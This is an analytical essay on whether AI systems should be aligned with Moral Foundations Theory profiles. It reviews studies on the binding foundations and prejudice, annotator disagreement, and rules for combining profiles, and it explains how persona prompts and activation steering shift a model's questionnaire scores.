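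Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition*, write that tolerating the binding foundations amounts to valuing them positively. But people normally speak of tolerating something only when they disapprove of it. An atheist who defends a neighbour's right to fast values the neighbour's freedom, even if he thinks the fast is pointless.

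Respect has limits that depend on whose life is affected. The Brahmin's conviction should weigh heavily in deciding what to serve him, but only lightly in deciding what to serve his guests. In the case of the student and her unhappy sister, the father's belief that his daughters owe him an honest answer is a reason for the student to take his question seriously. But it doesn't cancel the sister's conviction that her health is private, which deserves respect for the same reason.

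Supplying the premise this way also makes the kind of intuition matter less. A person who opposes euthanasia because they feel life is sacred deserves the same respect as one who opposes it after years of study. MFT can help a company notice convictions that its own staff don't share, but the reason for respecting those convictions doesn't depend on whether they belong to an evolved foundation.

### Understanding without endorsement

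The modest answer is that a system needs to understand people's intuitions to be useful to them. Similarly, Graham and colleagues hope the theory will give people a language for understanding moralities that aren't their own. They quote Isaiah Berlin's view that a person can understand why someone pursues a value without pursuing it too.

On this view, the father's respect for authority is a fact about the situation, like the cost of the university fees. A chatbot with this information can warn the student that he may take silence as an insult, and suggest that she tell him openly that she has made a promise. It can do this without endorsing the idea that fathers are entitled to answers. Even Harris and Singer could accept this, since promoting human welfare requires knowing what upsets people.

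However, understanding alone can't fully supply the missing premise. Once the chatbot has described how the father, the sister and the student each see the matter, the student may still ask what she should do, and accurate knowledge of everyone's intuitions doesn't determine the answer. The same knowledge would also help somebody manipulate the family, so a system needs some other value to guide how it uses that knowledge.

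### When binding foundations accompany prejudice

Respect and understanding are harder to recommend for intuitions that go along with hostility to other people than for mourning customs. Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi (2014) argued that this is a general problem with the binding foundations. They compared moral foundations scores with two other traits. Right-wing authoritarianism is a tendency to submit to established authorities, keep to convention and favour harsh treatment of those who don't. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others.

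Conservatives' higher authoritarianism statistically accounted for their higher scores on the "binding" concerns of loyalty, authority and purity, and liberals' lower social dominance accounted for their higher scores on care and fairness. People with high binding scores were also more hostile to other groups and more supportive of discrimination, while people with high care and fairness scores were less so. Kugler and colleagues suggested that such findings might lead some people to question whether psychologists should call the binding concerns moral.

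Strupp-Levitsky, Jost and colleagues surveyed 225 New York University students to look for the motives behind the foundations. The table gives some of the correlations. Need for closure is a wish for definite answers, and economic system justification is a tendency to see the existing economic order as fair.

| Foundation | Empathy | Need for closure | Economic system justification |
|---|---|---|---|
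| Care | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| Fairness | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Authority | −0.03 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Purity | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The pattern is clear but the correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.33 means that need for closure accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in authority scores. Students at one university in New York are also an unusual sample for studying respect for authority.

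Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues also cite surveys of two nationally representative samples, one taken shortly before the London bombings of July 2005 and one shortly after. Respondents in the second survey endorsed loyalty more and fairness less, and were more prejudiced against Muslims and immigrants.

The evidence for a link between binding foundations and prejudice is fairly strong, but its explanation is uncertain. Authoritarianism scales and the authority and purity scales all include questions about obedience and traditional morals, so using authoritarianism to explain respect for authority may partly mean measuring one attitude twice. Later studies arranged the same variables in different orders. In *A closer look at intergroup threat within the dual process model framework*, Hadarics and Kende found that moral foundations partly mediated the effect of social dominance on feeling threatened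 by immigration. In *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, Morris and Stewart (2022) found that social dominance mediated the effect of care and fairness on attitudes to immigrants. Both arrangements fitted the data, so neither study shows which variables cause which.

It also matters whom people apply their moral concerns to. *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group* measured moral concern for British people and for immigrants separately. Political position accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in care and fairness towards the out-group, and about 14 per cent of the variation in binding concerns for the in-group. More conservative participants also tended to favour their own group when they applied care and fairness. Care can therefore also accompany prejudice, if people reserve it for their own group. Other psychologists found that people who endorsed the binding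 foundations were more likely to support the torture of out-group members, but this link was weaker among those with a strong moral identity.

Haidt and Graham had already answered this kind of criticism in 2007. They objected to the theory that people become conservative partly to reduce fear and uncertainty, and wrote that it led to "open expressions of self-righteousness and contempt". In their view, liberal psychologists were refusing to recognize other people's moral principles as moral. Haidt and Kesebir (2010) made the point more generally, calling it parochial to believe in a single moral domain that happens to contain the values of the secular academics who defined it. If those academics decide which intuitions count, people from one political culture are judging the values of all the others.

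This complaint is fair for some of the evidence. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues note that people who endorse the binding foundations do worse on tests of moral sophistication in the tradition of Piaget and Kohlberg. But Kohlberg put loyalty and authority at a lower stage by design, so the tests aren't independent evidence that loyalty and authority belong there.

Jost's own reasoning also counts against using motives to dismiss the binding foundations. In his review of Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*, which The Monkey Cage's *Jost Haidt* (2012) quotes at length, he insists that explaining a belief is different from explaining it away, and that a belief's origin is a separate question from its validity. If so, a taste for authority that comes from fear could still be justified, just as a concern for fairness that comes from empathy could be mistaken.

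But Haidt and Graham's answer doesn't show that the intuitions deserve weight either. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues accuse them of "argument by assertion" for calling the binding preferences moral without giving evidence. Both sides use "moral" in two senses. A father who feels that his daughter would pollute the family by marrying a man of lower caste has a moral conviction in the descriptive sense, since he experiences it as one. Whether the conviction has merit is a normative question. Jost objected in 2009 that calling loyalty, authority and purity "moral" could legitimize jingoism, blind obedience and racism, and Graham and colleagues accepted this as a valid criticism of earlier writings that had "blurred the line" between description and justification.

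A company can decide how its chatbot should answer this father without settling whether purity is a moral concern. If he asks for help with his own prayers, his convictions should guide the reply. If he asks for a letter that will frighten his daughter out of the marriage, she and her fiancé would suffer for an intuition they don't share. Religious people can see this difference as well as secular liberals can, and the daughter may be as devout as her father.

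### Haidt's own position

Haidt has a normative view, although MFT doesn't. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he proposes "Durkheimian utilitarianism" as a guide to laws and public policy. Utilitarians judge actions or rules by the total good they produce. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that people need to belong to something larger than themselves. Haidt therefore thinks lawmakers who want to produce the most good should take account of how much people depend on cohesive groups.

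The binding foundations therefore matter for their effects. Haidt says that conservatives are "on to something" when they expect the world without countries or religion in John Lennon's song "Imagine" to turn into hell. He and Graham had written in 2007 that long-established traditions and institutions deserve the benefit of the doubt, and that people shouldn't tear them down whenever one group complains. Haidt also calls anyone who wants a single moral order for all societies "a fundamentalist of one sort or another".

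The fact that people have an intuition does not show that it deserves weight. Art and Popular Culture's *The Righteous Mind* quotes Haidt as saying that the ethic of divinity is "sometimes incompatible with compassion, egalitarianism, and basic human rights". He also warns in the book against using his cooperation-based definition of morality as a standard of what is good, because fascist societies and cults could meet it. For Haidt, a rule about obedience is justified only if it makes people's lives go better. An AI company that followed him would need evidence of how such rules affect families and communities, which a moral profile does not provide.

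Others have concluded from Haidt's research that because people moralize more than harm, morality should include more than harm. *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019) criticizes this inference in philosophers such as Jesse Prinz, who objects that moral theories built on harm abandon ordinary intuitions about what is wrong. The paper notes that Haidt and his colleagues sometimes reason the same way, although at other times they are careful to say that their claims are descriptive.

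It mainly disputes the evidence for the wider description. In the 1993 study by Haidt, Koller and Dias, richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities judged acts such as cleaning a bathroom with the national flag. Most of the richer Philadelphians were permissive, while most of the poorer people in Recife condemned the acts. But the researchers looked only for harm to other individuals. Participants may have thought that God or the community would suffer, or counted their own distress as harm, since the researchers had asked them to imagine watching the acts.

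The point about God and the community is good. The point about distress needs more support, because an average of 73 per cent across the groups said the disgusting acts would bother them, and the groups still disagreed about whether the acts were wrong. The paper suggests that richer, more westernized participants may have learned from liberal legal traditions not to count offence as harm. That could be true, but the study didn't test it.

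Even perfect evidence about people's moral intuitions would not show that those intuitions are right. If everyone in Recife condemned using a flag as a cleaning rag, and nobody there thought it hurt anyone, we would know that their morality was broader than that of the richer Philadelphians. A broader morality could be wiser because it includes something others have overlooked, but it could also contain more mistakes.

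### Moral progress

Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent in 2021. Jost uses the mistreatment of interracial couples as an example against Haidt, because it was partly motivated by disgust. He thinks liberals' concern for people outside their own group is a "tremendous cultural achievement", and that Haidt is wrong to treat it as a narrow set of tastes.

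If chatbots had existed in 1958, one that accurately represented the public's intuitions would have advised these couples not to marry, and a better survey of those intuitions would not have improved its advice.

A fixed list of foundations also has trouble describing what changed. If Americans had merely stopped feeling disgust at interracial couples, their average purity score might have been the same in both years, and their moral profile wouldn't show the change. The score might instead have fallen, but it could also have fallen because fewer people went to church. We can't tell from the scores whether people improved morally or just changed their habits.

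A defender of MFT can answer that the foundations are "not the finished buildings". They make some moralities easier to build than others, but a society can always build a new morality on the same foundations. Reformers have often done this. In his 1963 speech in Washington, Martin Luther King described the Declaration of Independence as a promise that America had broken to its Black citizens. He was appealing to fairness and also to loyalty, since he asked Americans to live up to their country's founding ideals. The theory can therefore accommodate great moral change, and may even help explain why some appeals succeed.

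This answers the objection that MFT makes progress impossible. It doesn't explain why the change was progress, because people can also use fairness and loyalty to build something worse, as Hitler did. Judging the change to be progress requires a standard from outside the list of foundations. Wide reflective equilibrium offers one. Disgust at interracial couples did not survive that kind of examination, because it depended on false beliefs about race and made couples suffer for other people's feelings. Some intuitions that nearly everyone shares today might also fail, and we can't tell which by surveying how many people share them.

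## Choosing whose profile to use and how to combine profiles

A company that decides to give moral intuitions some weight still has to decide whose intuitions to use and what to do when they conflict. MFT can help the company notice these conflicts but has no rule for resolving them. The company has to pick a rule, and different rules can produce different advice for the same user.

### What a list of foundations can reveal

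Suppose a company is planning a chatbot that imitates dead relatives by drawing on their old messages. The staff discuss whether it will distress grieving customers and whether the price is fair. If they worked through MFT's list of foundations, they would also have to ask about purity, and might realize that some families would see the imitation as a desecration of the dead, however comforting it was. The strongest argument for using MFT to choose an AI system's values is that it can help developers notice disagreements they may otherwise miss because they all have similar moral views. The list only has to include concerns the staff would overlook, so it can be useful for this even if the foundations aren't innate and people's scores are inaccurate.

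*The Implications of Diverse Human Moral Foundations for Assessing the Ethicality of Artificial Intelligence* (Telkamp and Anderson, 2022) proposes that people consider an organization's AI ethical to the extent that it fits their own moral foundations. People make this judgment separately about the organization's decision to use AI, its handling of data and the AI's decisions. If a hospital used AI to plan the care of dying patients, one relative might ask whether patients suffered less, another whether a senior doctor had approved each plan, and a third whether a machine should have any part in a death. The hospital could fully satisfy the first relative and still offend the third.

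Telkamp and Anderson's argument is theoretical. Liu and Moore (2025) provide some related evidence in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, which reports three experiments with 804 people in total. Participants read, for example, that an AI system had flagged a loan manager for rejecting unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. Their trust in the system and their willingness to have the manager investigated depended partly on whether the verdict suited their politics, even after controlling for their general attitudes to AI. The experiments measured political beliefs, not moral foundations, so they support the general idea more than they support Moral Foundations Theory.

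Telkamp and Anderson also suggest moral reframing, which means presenting a proposal in terms of the listener's own foundations. The hospital could tell the second relative that the system follows the senior doctors' guidelines. This may well make the relative more comfortable, but it doesn't show that the hospital should use the system.

### Do moral foundations predict what people find offensive?

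AI companies pay people called annotators to label text as offensive or harmful, and train models on the labels. If annotators' moral foundations strongly affected their labels, a company would have good reason to measure those foundations.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, tested this with 4,309 people from 21 countries. Each participant rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language items, mostly social media comments, on a five-point scale and then completed MFQ-2. The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of Asian countries that included China. Regional differences in care and purity scores statistically accounted for a small part of these gaps.

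Within a country, someone whose care score was one point above the national average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the figure was 0.05. These effects are small. If care scores within a country have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and offensiveness ratings have one of 1.3, care accounts for (0.14 × 0.7 ÷ 1.3)², or about 0.6 per cent, of the variation in ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for countries and 0.7 per cent for regions, so most of the variation between individuals must come from something other than their care and purity scores.

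Participants also answered the questionnaire after reading the comments, and the dozens of insults may have made some of them more concerned about care. Davani and colleagues still conclude that aligning models with people's moral foundations could be effective and efficient, but their coefficients give that conclusion little support.

A second analysis of the same data is less favourable still. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the researchers sorted the participants into six clusters with similar moral profiles and compared these with the eight regions. For each group they calculated:

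group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with people outside it

A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. After correction for multiple tests, the value was significantly above 1 for three of the eight regions but only one of the six moral clusters. In the cluster of people who agreed least with the MFQ-2 statements, the value was 0.75, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Region was therefore a somewhat better guide than moral profile to which annotators would agree.

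*PluriHarms* (2026) also found weak effects, using a wider set of traits. Its best model of how harmful people found prompts used 24 predictors drawn from annotators' demographic and psychological traits. The model explained about 7 per cent of the variation in ratings.

Small effects can still matter when a company labels millions of comments, because a slight shift in the average changes the labels on borderline ones. The foundations may also be more useful for finding the kinds of content people disagree about than for predicting individual ratings. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators rated AI-generated images and explained their ratings. Explanations that expressed care or purity were associated with higher harm ratings and slightly less agreement between annotators.

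Recruiting annotators of different ages and genders may not be enough to include these different views. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant link between annotators' moral foundations scores and their age or gender. Recruiting from more countries seems to help. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found only eight safety datasets, among 1,062 candidates, that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of the eight, raters' cultural background predicted their safety ratings even after controlling for demographics. Without raters from enough cultures, roughly 10 per cent of the items would probably have been labelled safe even though people from some culture considered them unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues defined cultures by the World Values Survey, so a company can act on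 this result without using MFT.

### One decision under several rules

A company that recruits varied people can see that they disagree, but it still has to decide what its chatbot should say. In an example with invented numbers, group A makes up 70 per cent of a country's population and averages 2.0 for loyalty to family, on a scale from 1 to 5. Group B makes up the other 30 per cent and averages 4.5. A user has discovered that his brother, who owns a restaurant, hides part of its income from the tax office, and he asks a chatbot what to do.

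The company has programmed the chatbot to use a loyalty score as follows:

- Below 2.5, it advises the user to report his brother now.
- From 2.5 to 3.5, it advises him to warn his brother, and to report him if he doesn't pay within a month.
- Above 3.5, it advises him not to report his brother at all.

The national average is 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 2.75. The world average in this example is 3.8.

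| Rule | Loyalty score used | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's profile | 2.0 | Report him now |
| National average | 2.75 | Warn him first |
| World average | 3.8 | Don't report him |
| Equal weight for every foundation | 3.0, the midpoint | Warn him first |
| Each user's own profile | 2.0 or 4.5 | Report him now (group A), don't report him (group B) |
| Principles chosen by a fair procedure | None | Depends on what people agree to |

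Neither group holds the view implied by the national average. People in group A may think a warning gives the brother a month to destroy his accounts, while people in group B may think that threatening a brother is already a betrayal. The warning could still be a good compromise if it is everyone's second choice, but the company can't tell that from the average, because a country where everyone scored 2.75, and so wanted the warning, would have the same average.

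Using a world average would mean overruling 70 per cent of people in this country because of what people elsewhere think. If every person counted equally, India and China would make up more than a third of the average. The scores would also need to be comparable between countries, and MFQ-2 scores are more comparable for some foundations than for others.

Giving every foundation equal weight is less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on how psychologists have drawn up the list. With the original five foundations, fairness gets 20 per cent of the total weight. MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which together get 33 per cent of the weight across its six foundations. Switching lists would therefore make the chatbot give fairness much more weight, even though nobody's morals had changed. Equal weighting also ignores what people say matters to them, so it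 doesn't represent anyone in particular.

Using each user's own profile avoids imposing one group's view on the other, and it is probably the best of these rules for many questions, such as how to plan a family funeral. It works less well here because the advice also affects the user's brother and the country's other taxpayers, whose profiles are left out. If the user had a sister with a different profile, the chatbot could tell one of them to report their brother and the other to protect him.

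The scores also have to measure the values relevant to the question. MFQ-2 doesn't ask about loyalty to family, so a patriot who scores high on loyalty might still want to report a relative who cheats on taxes. A company that relied on that score to advise people about reporting relatives could give the opposite of the advice that fits their values.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A rule does not have to produce a single verdict. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect people's different values.

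An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate. Its reply would include the reasons some people would report the brother, the reasons others would protect him, and what the law requires. This is informative, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the user may still want to know what to do.

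A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a particular standpoint on request. If a user says that nobody in his family reports a relative, the model can advise him from that standpoint. The company still needs a default for users who don't mention their values, and some limit on which standpoints the model will adopt.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. In the example, it would answer "report him" 70 per cent of the time and "don't report him" 30 per cent of the time. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents in research, but it is a poor rule for giving advice. If the model doesn't know which group a user belongs to, the chance that its answer matches the view of the user's group is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. Always giving the majority's answer would match 70 per cent of users. Although the distribution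 is right for the population, many users would by chance get advice based on the other group's morality.

Sorensen and colleagues also present evidence that standard alignment training can make models less distributionally pluralistic. This fits Russo and colleagues' finding that models tend to settle on a single verdict where people disagree. But making a model's verdicts more varied might not improve its advice to anyone, so a company should first decide which kind of pluralism its product needs.

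### Standards for people and standards for machines

All the profiles in the example describe how people judge other people. It doesn't follow that they want an AI system to act in the same way, or that they would approve of a company that programmed it to.

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested this with 1,002 American adults. In their scenario, a runaway mine train is about to kill the four miners on board. Diverting it would save them but kill one miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four cases: a repairman at the switch, a repair robot, the same robot with a note that the company's engineers had programmed it, or the engineers when they programmed the robot.

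| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but they were less willing to sacrifice the one miner when the description mentioned engineers. The share who said the train should be diverted was 13.4 percentage points lower for the engineers than for the robot, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But a company that copies human conduct needs to compare the engineers with the repairman, and that difference was only 7.8 points, with borderline evidence (p = 0.058).

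Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to leaving such a decision to a machine at all. The first explanation applies to chatbots too. Someone could approve of a man who reports his brother and still object to a company training its chatbot to recommend reporting, because the man is deciding about his own family while the company is making a policy for millions of families.

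Participants also rated how much each moral foundation matters in judging people and in judging AI. On average, they rated purity 1.3 to 1.9 points higher for AI than for people, depending on which case they read. This is a large difference on a five-point scale. Chen and Xie had not planned this analysis, and it isn't clear what participants took purity in a machine to mean. Still, if the result holds up, a company that used people's ordinary purity scores as a target would seriously underestimate how much purity they expect from AI.

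Other research suggests that people judge machines by different standards. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors* (2022) compared how participants judged the same kinds of moral violation by people and by artificial agents. Participants more often thought the artificial agent had done nothing wrong, or that it had violated a different foundation. They were especially unlikely to see its acts as subversion or oppression, perhaps because they don't think of a machine as having a place in a human hierarchy.

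Asking people about AI directly would avoid some of these problems. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether companies should develop various AI systems, including an AI lawyer and a nutrition adviser, and looked for moral foundations in their reasons. Loyalty came up too rarely to analyse. These uses gave people little occasion to think about loyalty, so the result may not extend to a chatbot that gives advice about families. But it shows that foundations that matter in a general questionnaire may hardly matter for a particular product.

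### Objections to preferences and lists

Some critics object to how researchers turn values into something a company can add up. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, most of the papers it reviewed use preferences as a stand-in for values, which can reduce complex cultural ideas to a choice between two answers. Gabriel gives further reasons not to align AI with preferences. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, including about other people's sexuality. Those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they deserve.

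Adding up preferences also hides differences between kinds of value. Suppose a user gives the strongest possible rating to avoiding both mushrooms and pork, mushrooms because he dislikes the taste and pork because he is a Muslim. The two ratings are identical because they record only the strength of each preference, not the reason for it. An assistant that orders his meals could reasonably suggest a cheap mushroom dish, but no discount would make pork acceptable. Knowing his reasons would also help the assistant predict other things, such as whether he will want to avoid alcohol and whether his views are likely to change.

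MFT improves on a single scale of preference by separating several kinds of moral concern, but a moral profile still reduces each foundation to a single score. Two people can both score 4 on purity even if one would break a food rule for a thousand euros and the other would refuse any amount. The 2009 study of taboo trade-offs measured this difference, but neither MFQ-1 nor MFQ-2 does.

Another approach is to replace the list with a better-justified one. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) proposes survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. Hou and Green derive these five values from what humanity needs to exist, rather than from what people feel. They argue that if everyone rejected any one of the five, humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything.

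One advantage of the list is that a prejudice can't get onto it just by being common. But the argument shows only that people must have these things to some degree, not how much of each they should have or who should bear the burden. Reporting the brother and protecting him are both compatible with the survival of the species. Hou and Green accept that their values are very abstract and that organizations would have to work out more specific principles from them. Most of the moral disagreement would come back at that stage.

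In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as a target altogether. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. We expect a doctor to keep patients' secrets because her role requires it, whatever her own loyalty score. A chatbot that gives personal advice might similarly owe its users confidentiality and honest information about the law, whichever group they come from.

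### Principles that people can accept

Gabriel also thinks people should look for principles they can share. He argues that even if a company discovered the true moral theory, it could not convince everyone by evidence and argument, and building the theory into powerful AI would impose it on those who disagreed. He considers three ways for free and equal people to find such principles.

One approach is to look for principles that most people already endorse, though perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate, since religious and secular traditions have each found their own grounds for them. According to Gabriel, rights not to be harmed have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. In the example, human rights would forbid the chatbot from helping someone torture the brother, but they don't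 settle whether to report him.

Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own social position or moral beliefs, so they can't favour themselves. Someone who could be the user, the brother or another taxpayer, and could belong to either group, would have little reason to let group A's view govern everyone. They might prefer a chatbot that explains the law and the likely consequences, and doesn't press anyone to report a relative unless somebody is in danger.

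Gabriel and others at Google DeepMind later tested a version of this in five studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023). Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their own position in the group were more likely to choose an assistant that helped the worst-off, and more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. This suggests that the procedure can produce principles people will stand by. However, participants still knew their own moral beliefs, which no experimenter can make them forget, so the studies are better evidence about sharing resources than about disagreements over loyalty or purity.

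The remaining way is social choice, which combines individual views by a voting rule or a formula. The averages in the example are a simple form of it. More sophisticated rules have problems too. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the options for dealing with the brother like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | Warn | Stay silent |
| 2 | Warn | Stay silent | Report |
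| 3 | Stay silent | Report | Warn |

Two groups out of three prefer reporting to warning, two prefer warning to silence, and two prefer silence to reporting. Whatever the chatbot advises, a majority would prefer a different option. Gabriel cites a family of theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's, showing that every rule for combining rankings violates some condition that seems reasonable.

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that an AI system's makers must be able to justify its behaviour to everyone it affects, and that it isn't enough for the system to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the tax example, the makers couldn't justify relying on the user's own profile, because neither the brother nor the taxpayers have any reason to accept it as the standard.

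Gabriel's approach is not fully neutral, because it gives fairness a special status. It starts from the idea that people are free and equal, but somebody who gives great weight to authority may think that elders or clergy should decide which values an AI represents. Averaging moral profiles has the same limit, since an average counts each person's score equally. Any rule for combining people's values has to rely on some value that not everybody shares, and equality among the people affected is easier to defend to all of them than the authority of one group's elders.

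### What AI companies have chosen

Two leading AI developers have published documents on how their models should handle moral disagreement, and neither document relies on Moral Foundations Theory. Anthropic's Claude constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. Where ethical traditions conflict, the constitution favours cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept. This is close to Gabriel's aim, although Anthropic wrote the terms itself.

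The constitution also lists unranked values for Claude to weigh by judgement, including people's welfare, fairness, legitimate authority, and human communities and traditions. The list has rough equivalents of MFT's care, fairness, authority and loyalty foundations, but no clear equivalent of purity. Anthropic could ask users who value purity, including many religious users, whether Claude takes their concerns seriously. The gap doesn't show that Anthropic should add purity to the list.

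The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, giving each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. This combines Overton pluralism with a kind of population weighting. It works well for questions of fact, where evidence can correct popular mistakes. But evidence can't settle how much loyalty the man owes his dishonest brother, so popularity would play a larger part, and the answer would again depend on which population OpenAI had in mind.

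In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had also surveyed about 1,000 people from around the world, asking them to rank possible answers to contested questions, and had changed parts of the Model Spec in response. Unlike a moral profile, these rankings show which answers people will accept from a chatbot. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which of the public's views to adopt.

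## Setting a model to a chosen moral profile

To make a chatbot's answers fit a chosen moral profile, a company can describe the profile in the prompt, change the model's internal activity while it answers, or train the model on suitable examples. All three methods can shift a model's scores, but there is much less evidence that they change its advice in the intended way.

### A persona in the prompt

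The simplest method is to put a description of a person or a set of values before each question and compare the answers with the model's usual ones. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* tried this on six small models. The researchers first checked the answers to two control questions, one that attentive people rate low and one that they rate high. Three models failed this check, but their average scores still looked close to those of Norwegian respondents because the models gave much the same answer to every question.

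For the other three models, the researchers wrote a persona of an adult Norwegian who grew up in a welfare society, probably has slightly more education than average, and has moderate moral views typical of the country. The persona contained no scores and didn't mention any foundation. They then measured each model's squared distance from the Norwegian average, using a formula that gives less weight to gaps in directions where Norwegians vary a lot.

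| Model | Distance without persona | Distance with persona | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% |

By this formula, individual Norwegians are about 5 from the Norwegian average, because there are five foundations. With the persona, every model was therefore closer to the average Norwegian than a typical Norwegian is. That may suit a company that wants one default for Norway, but the persona doesn't reflect how much Norwegians differ. The researchers wrote the persona to describe the same sample they tested it against, so it might match other Norwegians less well.

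Two other personas described the values themselves, one putting vulnerable people and fair treatment first and the other loyalty, institutions and tradition. Switching between them moved the individualizing and binding averages by a combined 20 to 33 points, on scales from 6 to 36. These personas nearly specify the answers, so the result mainly shows that the models can follow instructions.

### How a steering vector works

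Activation steering changes a model's activations while it answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can't do it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used this procedure:

1. Collect about 200 short scenes in which someone violates a foundation, such as loyalty, and about 200 in which someone only breaks a social convention. GPT-5-mini wrote most of the scenes in the style of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and human experts reviewed them.
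2. Give the model each scene and record its activations at one layer, at the end of the text.
3. Average the activations for each set of scenes, subtract the convention average from the loyalty average, and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the steering vector.
4. When the model answers a new question, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at the same layer.

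Suppose a layer had only two activations, rather than the thousands in a real model. If they average (5, 2) for the loyalty scenes and (2, −2) for the convention scenes, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the steering vector (0.6, 0.8). The researchers set the strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activations at that layer. If that length is 10, a strength of 0.2 means adding 0.2 × 10 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.2, 1.6). A negative strength subtracts the vector and should make loyalty count for less in the model's answers.

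### Results from 14 models

The researchers steered 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were basic text predictors and half were versions trained to follow instructions. The researchers tried seven steering strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 at every layer and scored the models' answers to MFQ-2, merging equality and proportionality into fairness.

In 68 of the 70 pairings of five foundations with 14 models, the score for the targeted foundation rose and fell almost exactly in proportion to the strength. The exceptions were care and authority in one Qwen3 model.

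That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the layer for each pair by how well steering at that layer moved the same questionnaire scores. Small changes to a model's activations often produce roughly proportional changes in its answers, whatever their direction. With dozens of layers to choose from, even a random vector might often have passed, and the researchers don't report steering with random vectors.

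The size of the effect also varied widely. The reported slope for the instruction-trained Mistral model was 2.62, so the strongest setting would raise a score by about half a point on the five-point scale. The slope for the basic Mistral model was 0.13, so the same setting would raise a score by less than 0.03 points. By comparison, Egypt and Ireland differ by 1.68 points on purity. In one Llama model, authority responded less than a fifth as strongly as care, so steering had the least effect on a foundation that many models underweight.

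A single vector may mix several ideas, so the researchers also tried sparse features. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations into many thousands of features, of which only a few dozen are active at once. One care feature responded to descriptions of physical suffering and another to emotional distress. The researchers added the ten features most similar to each foundation's vector and steered four models with the sum. In 17 of 20 pairs of model and foundation, this moved the score more than the ordinary vector did.

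Some of these features are harder to interpret. The features the study lists under authority include one for polite, expert-style explanations and another for job titles such as "assistant professor". Steering with features like these could make a chatbot sound more authoritative without making it give more weight to authority.

To see whether steering affected results on other tests, the researchers made a vector by subtracting authority scenes from care scenes, then gave the steered models a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Pushing a model towards care should raise its scores for values such as benevolence and lower them for values such as tradition. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, more than the half expected by chance, though some of the measures are averages of others, so the cases are not all independent. The push should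 also have made the models describe themselves as more liberal, but only 4 of 14 did. This is weak evidence that steering a moral foundation also changes a model's stated politics.

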